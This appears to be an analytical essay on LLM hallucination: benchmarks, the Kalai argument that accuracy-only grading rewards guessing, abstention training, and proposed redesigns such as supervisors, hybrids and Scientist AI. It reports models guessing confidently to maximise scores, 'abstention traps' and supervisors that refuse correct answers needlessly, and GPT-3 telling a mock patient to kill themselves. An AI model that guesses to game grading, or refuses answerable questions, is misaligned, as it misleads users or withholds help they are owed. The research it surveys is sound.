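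A model can also achieve a low rate by attempting hardly anything it might get wrong. In an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis ranked MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first with a rate of 1%. Argon isn't an extreme case of this, but its index score isn't among the top three, which, with a rate of 4%, means it gets fewer than half the questions right. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right. Carbon's results are more impressive, since its accuracy is only about nine points below Fable 5.1's and it makes roughly a fifth as many errors.

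#### Whether size still matters

The *Nature* study found that, as computation grew, models that lacked the right answer became more likely to give a wrong one. Later evidence doesn't show the same trend, but it isn't very reassuring. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models have more knowledge but don't consistently guess less when they lack the answer. *AbstentionBench* found much the same for unanswerable questions.

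HalluHard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, seems to disagree, but mostly because it calculates the hallucination rate differently. It has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports an average hallucination rate of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for the full GPT-5, with a similar decline from the smallest Claude model to the largest. HalluHard calculates this rate over what a model gets right as well as what it doesn't, so the rate falls when a model knows more, even if the model is no more cautious.

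HalluHard also covers models with web search, which Zhou and colleagues left out. Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from around 60% to about 30%. It was much better at preventing invented sources than false claims about real ones. On research questions, search reduced the rate of invented or wrong references from 38.6% to 7%, but in 29.5% of cases the source still didn't support the model's claim, an error that people would miss if they checked only that the source exists.

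### Changes of wording

There is little later evidence on wording, partly because leaderboards usually fix one prompt to treat every model alike. *AA-Omniscience* uses a single template, so its results can't show how models would respond to the same questions worded differently. Jackson and colleagues have published a tenth of the questions, which would let others test this.

*AbstentionBench* provides an indirect answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues added an instruction describing situations in which a model shouldn't answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, and rarely on questions they should have answered. The researchers doubt that this cures the underlying weakness. In the models of early 2025, caution still depended on someone asking for it, so a dog owner who typed only the question about prednisone wouldn't benefit unless the company behind the chatbot had added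 the instruction.

Evaluators still test for this problem. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Symmetry in one of its composite scores. This test checks whether a model's decision stays the same when someone rewords or reorders the options, or negates the question, which is closer to what users need than a test with a fixed prompt. But the *Nature* study had already found that newer models were less sensitive to wording, and measuring how far that improvement has gone would require testing current models with the same 15 wordings.

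### Puzzles that people find easy

Errors on easy questions are hard to track over time for a related reason. To separate the best models from one another, benchmark designers remove questions that most models get right, as they did in the October edition of *AA-Omniscience*. The remaining questions can't reveal failures on easy ones. Results from the medical school's clerical task suggest that routine work has become safer, but they come from only three runs per model.

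The main exception is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 because they were easy for people but hard for computers. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) reviewed 82 approaches to the ARC-AGI tests in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. Scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96%. The survey's central finding, however, is that every type of system did two to three times worse on the second version than on the first. The researchers infer "fundamental limitations" in combining simple rules into complex ones.

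The survey's own figures don't support this for the strongest models. Gemini 3 Deep Think fell only from 96% on the first version to 84.6% on the second. The large drops were mainly among systems that competed under tight limits on computing power, whose best results fell from 55.5% to 24%. Vahdati and colleagues reply that the leading models close the gap by spending more. That may be true, but it would show a limit on what people can afford rather than on what the design can do, and costs had been falling quickly.

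People also find the second version harder. The survey lists human performance as 100% on every version, but for the second version that figure comes from expert panels. The average online worker solved 77% of a public set from the first version, and the average participant in another study scored 60% on the second. The designers made the second version harder on purpose, so any solver should score lower on it. A drop in AI scores is evidence of a fundamental limit only if human scores don't fall similarly.

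#### A failure that dated in six months

The third version is interactive. The player enters a small game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. In a six-game preview in July 2025, the best system scored 12.58%, while most of the 1,200-plus human players finished their games. Vahdati and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that interactive learning remained unsolved.

At first the full release in March 2026 seemed to confirm this. In its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, gave the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, a score of 0.50% on games that people can solve completely. This is lower than the earlier 12.58% but doesn't show a decline, since the games and the systems were different. But in July the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for that model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which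 the foundation published on 3 September, reported 62.7%.

The last figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The foundation uses this harness to compare models because it is the same for every company. With a different harness, which included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day. A low score may therefore reflect the harness as well as the model.

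In April 2026, someone could have argued that a score of 0.50% called for a new kind of AI, and supported this with excellent measurements and a gap of more than 99 points between people and machines. By September they would have needed a new example, because the size of the failure had not indicated how long it would last.

Guessing lasted much longer. In 2023, GPT-4 almost never avoided answering a question. Three years later, GPT-5.6 Sol still gave wrong answers to 92% of the factual questions it didn't get right, despite an instruction to admit ignorance. Even Astra did so for half of the questions it didn't get right, in the same month as its ARC-AGI-3 result. The flaw was considerably smaller in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol, also an OpenAI model, but it persisted through changes in model size, the introduction of reasoning and several rounds of new training.

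### What makes a finding likely to last

Re-testing new models gives the most direct evidence and is often the cheapest way to get it. Researchers could give all 9,327 questions from the *Nature* study to the models of 2026 and see whether a safe area has appeared. They would need to add new questions of the same types, in case developers had trained on the published ones, and compare the results on the two sets. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis compared the public and private parts of its own test across 86 models and found an average difference of 0.2 points, which suggests that few models had merely learned the published answers.

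Publication dates also matter. The ARC-AGI-3 record of July 2026 stood for 41 days, much less time than *Nature* took to review one paper. Vahdati and colleagues publish their review as a "living survey" with dated editions, so readers can see which claims belong to which month. A journal article is harder to publish in dated editions, but its abstract can at least include the models and the year.

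A trend over several generations is better evidence than one result, especially if it covers several companies, because the flaw is then less likely to come from one model's quirks or one company's choices. Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 had equal scores, which turned out to be a poor guide to Gemini 4. There was already reason for caution in the data in November 2025. Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed far less than GPT-5, so a high rate of guessing was evidently not unavoidable in language models.

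Knowing what causes a flaw makes it possible to predict when it will stop. If models guess because they lack knowledge, the hallucination rate should fall as accuracy rises, but it didn't between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If they guess because their training rewards a definite answer, larger models and longer reasoning should make little difference, while changing the rewards should make a large one. The results for OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.6 Sol fit the second explanation better, but they aren't a test of it.

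## Whether the design causes the failures

The Cause premise needs comparisons in which only one thing differs between models, and the scores of successive OpenAI models don't provide one.

### What changed from one model to the next

When two things change together, a comparison can't show which one made the difference. Statisticians call this confounding, and the GPT family in the *Nature* study is a clear case. The details in the table below come from Zhou and colleagues. Reinforcement learning, which appears in three rows, means letting a model try out replies and training it to favor those that score highly.

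| Model | Parameters | Shaping up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (2020) | 175 billion | None |
| text-davinci-001 (2021) and 002 (2022) | 175 billion | Fine-tuning on people's demonstrations and the best model replies |
| text-davinci-003 (2022) | 175 billion | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2022) | Probably 175 billion | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, safety training, output filter |
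| GPT-4 (2023) | Undisclosed | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, safety training, rule-based rewards, output filter |

The number of parameters can't explain why text-davinci-003 avoids fewer questions than GPT-3 davinci, since both have 175 billion. New training text might, because OpenAI hasn't said how much of it the later model was trained on. Avoidance almost vanished between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and any part of the design could have changed between them. OpenAI's purpose also changed. GPT-3 was a text generator for programmers to build on, while the later models had to serve the public through ChatGPT.

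The effect of size is easier to isolate in some cases. All four GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, and all three raw LLaMA-2 models on 2 trillion, so the models within each series differ mainly in size. But the *Nature* study's trend line combines these series with the first LLaMA models and BLOOM. A model further along that line often comes from a different developer and was trained on different text, as well as with more computation.

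Three of the study's team and a colleague had warned about this problem in *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws* (Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), which calls size and scale a "rudimentary summary" of what distinguishes AI systems. They propose recording many design features of each system next to its score on each question, then training a program to predict the scores. The program could help to separate the influence of human feedback from that of the original training, but only if the two vary independently in the records. If every model with human feedback also has an output filter, for example, no statistical method can separate their effects.

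### What the pairs isolate

Comparing the raw and shaped-up models in each pair removes most of this confounding, because both had the same original training. The BLOOM pairs are particularly informative because BigScience's fine-tuning added only about 0.1% to 2.4% to the text each model had processed. The kind of extra training must therefore have mattered more than the amount.

BigScience also used no human ratings, yet its shaped-up models avoided fewer questions too, so raters' dislike of hedging can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning on solved tasks teaches a model to follow a question with an answer, which would remove stray text whether or not anyone disliked "I don't know".

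The LLaMA-2 pairs combine more training changes, so their effects are harder to separate. Meta used human feedback for general quality, fine-tuned the models on safe replies, collected more human feedback on safety, and trained the models to behave as if they had received safety instructions. Some of these steps may work against each other, because safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests while helpfulness ratings probably teach it to attempt the rest.

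### The aims behind the training

Zhou and colleagues suspect that two of the developers' aims made models unreliable. One was to excel on benchmarks, which reward more right answers even if a model misses some easy questions. The other was to make models look diligent by having them say something meaningful, even if it was wrong. The researchers trace the "reckless" wrong answers partly to developers trying to build models that are "never evasive". They don't conclude that scaling up or shaping up must make models unreliable.

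This explanation came after the results, and the team did not test it by training a model with different aims. The BLOOM pairs also suggest that avoidance can fall without any penalty on hedging. Still, the explanation is testable, and it matters for the recommendation. If the aims are the cause, developers could get a model that declines when it should by changing the aims, while keeping the same network, text and most of the methods. The flaw would then not justify replacing the architecture or ceasing to build general-purpose systems.

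### Why learning from text produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, gives a mathematical version of this explanation. The paper uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, such as an invented birthday. It argues that the first stage of training, on a large amount of text, makes such errors likely, and that later stages fail to remove them because of how researchers grade models.

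In the first stage, a model learns to give each possible text a probability, and it then writes texts according to those probabilities. Kalai and colleagues assume, generously, that the training text contains no errors. They compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a text is valid. The judge gets a pile of texts, half of them from the training source and half of them random errors. The model serves as the judge by calling a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

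error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it classifies as valid and those texts' share of the training source. It should be small after training, because otherwise raising or lowering all those probabilities together would make the model fit its training text better.

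If a model has no information about somebody's birthday, but its training source always gives a date, it learns that a date should follow but not which one. It therefore gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it judges every date invalid, which is right for all the false dates and wrong for the true one. The true date makes up half the pile, so the error rate in judging is 50%. There are two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", and δ is zero, so the formula gives an error rate in writing of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

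Real models know many birthdays, so Kalai and colleagues add a rule for facts that follow no pattern. A raw model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. The rule builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much remains unseen from the share of observations seen only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, which lower the 20% to about 18% with 100 million training examples and δ at zero.

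The proof does not assume that the model is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, or that it predicts one word at a time. A different kind of network trained to imitate the same text would face the same lower bound. This is a strong reason to doubt that replacing the architecture would reduce errors about rare facts.

Other errors do depend on the design. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as fragments such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Splitting words into fragments probably also contributes to the anagram failures in the *Nature* study, although R1's success suggests that written reasoning can sometimes compensate.

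A finished product can still avoid hallucinating. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would no longer imitate the distribution of ordinary text, so δ would be large, but that would not matter to its users. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, likewise says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain.

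### Why grading rewards guessing

The second half of the argument is that most benchmarks reward guessing. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by declining. Guessing therefore raises its expected score whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday it has a 1 in 365 chance of getting right.

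Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but a reply that admits ignorance may still score lower than a passable one that contains a hallucination.

They propose to state a confidence target t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Declining still earns 0, so answering pays only if

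p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which expands to p − pt > t − pt. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. The model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the target, and otherwise decline.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

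| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and the American SAT used to do it. The new part is telling the model about the penalty and building it into mainstream benchmarks, including programming benchmarks, instead of adding more hallucination tests.

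The algebra shows what a model should do to maximise a score, but not that benchmark scores determine how developers train their models, which would have to be true for grading to be a cause. Kalai and colleagues support that claim mainly by pointing out how prominent the benchmarks are.

### A follow-up and some objections

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They added an experiment with four leading models and the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They tried a simple check for guessing, in which a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. The model gives its first answer if they agree and otherwise declines to answer.

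| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Score when told that errors cost 1 point, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it, but would adopt it if the score included the penalty. This confirms that the choice of score can reverse a decision, though it doesn't show how often developers decide by a single score.

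At least one case doesn't fit easily. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is less accurate than the company's earlier o4-mini (16.0% against 20.6%), but it answers only 20.8% of questions wrongly, against 76.8% for o4-mini. OpenAI released it despite the lower accuracy, so accuracy on a benchmark like this one evidently isn't the only thing that determines whether a model is released.

GPT-5-mini also provides some of the clearest causal evidence in the paper. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit and to make its best guess, its share of non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, and accuracy rose to 21.8%. The network was the same in both conditions, so the added instruction must account for nearly all of the difference, which means that the model's caution depended on the situation and could be switched off.

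Making the models more cautious proved harder. The four leading models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Stating the rule was not enough to make them follow it well, so their overconfidence must come partly from their earlier training.

The definition of hallucination can also cause difficulties. *Innovation* (2026) explains that earlier work by Kalai and a colleague counts as a "fact" anything that the source of the training text might contain, with no separate notion of truth. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper partly avoids this problem by sorting texts into valid ones and errors from the start, but it then has to assume that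 the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real text to make hallucination worse.

Another difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question. A model could learn to adjust to penalties in tests and still guess in ordinary conversations. The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also leave out answers like "I would guess September", which may be the most useful kind of reply.

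### Changing only the reward

The best evidence on cause comes from experiments that train the same model in two ways. If researchers change only the reward and keep the starting model, questions and training method the same, any difference in the results comes from the reward or from chance. A comparison of released models is weaker evidence because anything else that differs between them could also explain the results.

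Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a raw model with 7 billion parameters. They trained two versions on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model couldn't always know the answer. One version earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The other earned the same points but also had to state its confidence q, and lost (1 − q)² points if it was right or q² if it was wrong.

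Under the second reward, if the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The expected reward is 0.64 for an answer with an 80% chance of being right and 0.25 for one with a 50% chance, so the model gains nothing by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right but whose correctness is easier to predict. With a logarithmic penalty, it can gain by doing this. If the model states its true confidence in a 50% answer, the expected reward is about −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0.

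| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the first reward was right 63% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by 37 points, the same error it would have if it always claimed to be certain. The second reward removed nearly all of that error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On subjects outside the training questions, the improvement was smaller, and stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average.

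Results in mathematics were similar, with the calibration error falling from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant first fine-tuned on written analyses of uncertainty was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. Damani and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may have erased some of what the model had learned.

These models still answer every question. Kalai and colleagues criticise calibration as a measure of hallucination, noting that a model could get every answer wrong, state 0% confidence each time and be perfectly calibrated. To prevent such errors, somebody has to use the stated confidence to withhold doubtful answers.

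#### Rewarding "I don't know"

Other experiments train models to decline to answer when unsure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) does this without changing the architecture, using a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is equivalent to the confidence-target rule. A λ of 3 sets the threshold at 75%, and a λ of 100, which the paper suggests for medical diagnosis, sets it at about 99%.

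An ordinary reward, given only for right answers, discourages a model from declining to answer. One common training method compares several replies to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that if a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know", this reward scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from them. If one guess happens to be right, the method strengthens guessing at the expense of "I don't know". Adding a third reward level that scores declining above a wrong answer lets the model learn from the first group too, because the method then strengthens "I don't know" over the wrong answers.

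*KARL* (2026) reports the expected result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a shaped-up model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. When the model was rewarded only for right answers to factual questions, its accuracy rose, but it stopped abstaining entirely and often hallucinated. The *Nature* study had found a similar shift from avoidance to wrong answers across released models, but in *KARL* the shift followed a known change in training.

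*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds, across several models and datasets, that changing the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Because the effect varies with the size of the change, it is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference between two models.

But rewarding "I don't know" can teach a model to decline before it has learned which questions it can answer. This can happen early in training, when the model gets few answers right and many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap", which stops accuracy from improving and can reduce it. If the model declines every time, all its replies earn the same reward, so comparing them provides no signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*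 (2026) proposes a fix for collapse in this kind of training.

These experiments make a good case that rewarding only right answers can cause guessing, and that the transformer architecture doesn't force a model to guess. They are less conclusive about whether such rewards caused GPT-4 to guess. The two experiments with named models used networks of 7 and 8 billion parameters and rewards that a program can check, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on human ratings. The closest evidence about GPT-4 is OpenAI's before-and-after comparison, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, which made the match worse. That supports the same explanation, but several kinds of reward may have contributed.

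### Errors on easy questions

The experiments also address only one of the three findings, that wrong answers have replaced avoidance. A model that learns to decline when its confidence is low might still give a wrong answer to 3913 plus 92 with high confidence.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that models make errors on easy questions because difficult examples may outweigh simple ones in the training text, especially if developers favour authoritative sources. This is plausible, but comparing the paired models can't test it, because both models in a pair learned from the same original text. Models also receive words as fragments, which is another plausible cause of errors on anagrams but is unlikely to explain errors on questions about cities.

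An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could train two models of the same size on the same amount of text, one with a larger share of easy examples, and compare their errors on easy questions. They could also train a third on individual letters and digits instead of fragments. If the extra easy examples removed the errors, developers could keep the architecture and change the training text. If only the third model improved, there would be a case for changing how models represent text.

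## Which redesigns are proposed and what supports them

Training a model on more easy sums may or may not remove its errors on them. Until somebody tests this, the Remedy premise has little support, however good the evidence for the other four premises. The proposed redesigns range from a line of text under the chat window to a system that doesn't hold conversations. Several of the milder ones come from the *Nature* article.

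### Where "fundamental" begins

If a fundamental shift means a new training target, architecture or range of tasks, then a new kind of network counts as one. A warning under the chat window does not, and the proposals between these two are harder to classify.

An external supervisor, for example, is a second AI system that checks answers before the user sees them. It can be seen as an added safeguard, because the underlying model stays the same, or as a redesign, because a product that used to answer everything now sometimes declines. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, has the same difficulty with classification. It separates designing a system from controlling it afterwards, but notes that the two overlap because people disagree about what belongs to the system. Its example is an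 external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons.

A new training target counts under this definition, so the definition may be too broad. OpenAI changed its training targets several times between 2021 and 2023. If each change was a fundamental shift, the GPT models had already undergone several when Zhou and colleagues called for one.

Calling a redesign fundamental is also good publicity. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the Montreal non-profit LawZero, says that LawZero's new mathematical framework represents "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI". LawZero released a paper the same day, and the system described in the paper was still under development.

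### Warnings

ChatGPT already tells its users that it can make mistakes. Because this notice is the same for every answer, it can't help them work out which answers are wrong. It is also doubtful that the notice makes people more careful in general, because participants in the *Nature* study's second survey accepted many wrong answers even though their whole task was to look for errors.

A warning that appears only on doubtful answers would be more useful, but it needs a way to predict errors. The ADeLe programs were only moderately accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks, so warnings based on them would often appear beside correct answers, and people might learn to ignore the warnings. Unlike most of the other proposals, though, a bad warning doesn't reduce the model's abilities.

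### Declining, and being stopped from answering

A reject option lets the model itself decline to answer. This proposal has the best direct evidence. Researchers have trained small models to say "I don't know" by changing only the reward, and Google's released Gemini 4 models guess far less than their predecessors. But some of the small models learned to decline too often, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by ten percentage points when Kalai and colleagues made it withhold answers it couldn't reproduce.

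A supervisor has a similar drawback, which gets worse as the model gets better. Take an invented supervisor that blocks 80% of wrong answers and, by mistake, 10% of right ones:

| Model's answers | Blocked | Right answers among those blocked | Wrong answers among those delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 right, 200 wrong | 240 | 80 (33%) | 40 of 760 (5.3%) |
| 950 right, 50 wrong | 135 | 95 (70%) | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |

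Two-thirds of the answers the supervisor blocks from the first model should be blocked. With the second model, most of the refusals are needless, even though the supervisor's accuracy is unchanged. A hospital might accept that, but a student revising for an exam would probably switch the supervisor off.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest using supervisors earlier, during training. Researchers would train an AI supervisor on data about people's expectations and oversights, then use it to shape up the model. The goal would be to find the right level of avoidance instead of eliminating it. Because this supervisor would change the model, the proposal belongs with the changes to training.

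### Training a model to make predictable errors

The most distinctive idea in the *Nature* article is the new loss function. Zhou and colleagues don't give a formula, but one could look like this:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × D + β × M

Here D is how far the model's failures depart from what people find hard, and M is how often people would accept its wrong answers as right. The developer chooses the weights α and β. Larger weights make the model's errors more predictable and easier to catch, but may reduce its ordinary performance.

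Either term can fall without the model becoming more accurate. A model can reduce D by getting worse at hard questions, since failing every question above some level of difficulty is perfectly predictable. It can reduce M by making its wrong answers so implausible that nobody believes them. Users might be better off with implausible mistakes than with plausible ones, but "I don't know" would be better still.

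Developers would also have to choose whose expectations to train on, since a model whose errors match a layperson's idea of hard chemistry could still surprise a chemist. In 2024, the datasets needed for this remedy were still too small.

### Specialised systems

Zhou and colleagues suggest building separate models for medicine and other critical areas. This is a fundamental change under the definition above because it narrows the range of tasks. A narrower range makes testing easier, because evaluators have fewer kinds of question to cover. But it doesn't remove errors by itself, since a model that answers only medical questions can still guess at them.

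Companies already sell such systems and supply some of the evidence for them. According to LawNext's *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026), the start-up Descrybe says that its legal system, DescrybeLM, did better than ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on a bar exam benchmark. Descrybe had an interest in the outcome, since it ran the comparison to test its own thesis that purpose-built legal AI gives meaningfully different results.

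The comparison's scoring log also recorded answers that sounded overconfident, which bears on reliability. Claude Opus 4.5 received three such flags, two of them on correct answers, and Gemini 3 Pro received one, on a correct answer. DescrybeLM received none in 200 outputs, but neither did ChatGPT 5.2, a general-purpose product, so avoiding an overconfident tone evidently doesn't require a system built for legal work. The counts are too small to support much of a conclusion about any of the four.

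Specialised systems answer a narrower range of questions. Someone who asks whether a pharmacist is liable for a wrong dose needs both law and medicine, and a medical system and a legal system might both refuse to answer.

### Hybrid systems

Gary Marcus wants to build "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic programs. Symbolic programs, such as calculators, databases and proof checkers, apply explicit rules to symbols. Given "Add 3913 and 92", the network would turn the words into 3913 + 92, the calculator would return 4005, and the network would write the reply. The calculator does the addition reliably, but the network can still misread the request or fail to use the calculator.

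Marcus bases his case on GPT-3 failures that he and Ernest Davis collected in 2020, in areas such as physical, biological and social reasoning. In one, the model suggested that a lawyer who found his suit stained on the morning of a hearing wear his bathing suit to court. When a later version was told that a cow died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again, it answered nine months from now. Marcus thinks the common cause is that these systems have no model of how the world works.

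He acknowledges that this evidence was thin. OpenAI never gave him and Davis access, so they tried about 150 examples through somebody else's account, and he says such tests can yield at best "a pretty good hunch". A newer version of GPT-3 also got some of the old questions right.

As a remedy, he cites Jurassic-X, a hybrid from the company AI21. He credits it with fixing similar errors "to some degree", including errors on questions about time, where a language model uses old information instead of new. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry produced a more striking result in 2024. In that system, a language model suggests lines and points to add to a diagram, and a symbolic program works out what follows. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier program solved ten.

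The main argument against building in symbols by hand is computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson". Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, summarises it as the claim that computation has driven progress reliably and hand-crafted structure has not. For example, in July 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language with no separate symbolic program.

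In 2022 Marcus attributed newer models' improvements mainly to the larger amount of text they had seen. This explanation is less persuasive for new olympiad problems than for the old GPT-3 questions. He can fairly say that a calculator is exact and uses little computation, and that there is no good reason to make a network do arithmetic without one.

The bigger limitation is that a hybrid needs an exact procedure to call on. Such procedures exist for addition and for moving discs in the Tower of Hanoi, but nobody has written one for deciding what to wear to court. So the best evidence for hybrids comes from tasks quite unlike many of the failures Marcus uses to argue for them.

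### World models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, agrees with Marcus that language models lack a model of the world but proposes that a network learn one, largely from video. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a system in which one part turns visual input into a compact description and another predicts how that description will change after a given action. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in this internal model and picks the one whose predicted result best fits its objective. It predicts descriptions instead of pixels because much of the detail in a video, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, is impossible to predict and irrelevant to most decisions.

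LeCun has pointed to failures such as one in a test by the company Nabla, recounted by Marcus, where GPT-3 told a mock patient that they should kill themselves. The theoretical worry behind world models is what philosophers call symbol grounding. Bakshi explains this as the question of whether a model's internal tokens connect to anything beyond other tokens, whereas people form their concepts by seeing and handling things. The GPT-3 example fits that worry, but it also fits the simpler explanation that GPT-3 had no safety training.

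Meta tested the design in V-JEPA 2, published in 2025. The network learned first from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan the movements of robot arms to pick up and put down objects in laboratories it had not seen during training. This is evidence that a network can learn a usable model of simple physical events, but it is very little evidence about whether such a system would answer questions about cities or drug doses more reliably than a language model.

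The new architecture may also be unnecessary, since developers already train leading models on images and video as well as text. LeCun argues that a model that has to generate every word or pixel wastes capacity on unpredictable detail, and so learns less about what matters. To settle this, researchers would need to train both kinds of model on the same data and compare them on the same questions, including some posed in words.

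### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose the largest change. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts to reach goals. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. Bengio founded LawZero in 2025 to build it, and the group developed the design further in 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages:

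1. Software rewrites each source as statements that are either true or false. A newspaper's claim that a bridge is safe becomes "this newspaper wrote on this date that the bridge is safe", which is true even if the bridge is about to fall down. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter as plain facts.
2. A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, including "the bridge is safe". Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and all the evidence. A component called the Explainer can suggest intermediate statements, such as "the cables are corroded", for the Predictor to assess along the way.
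3. Ordinary program code decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

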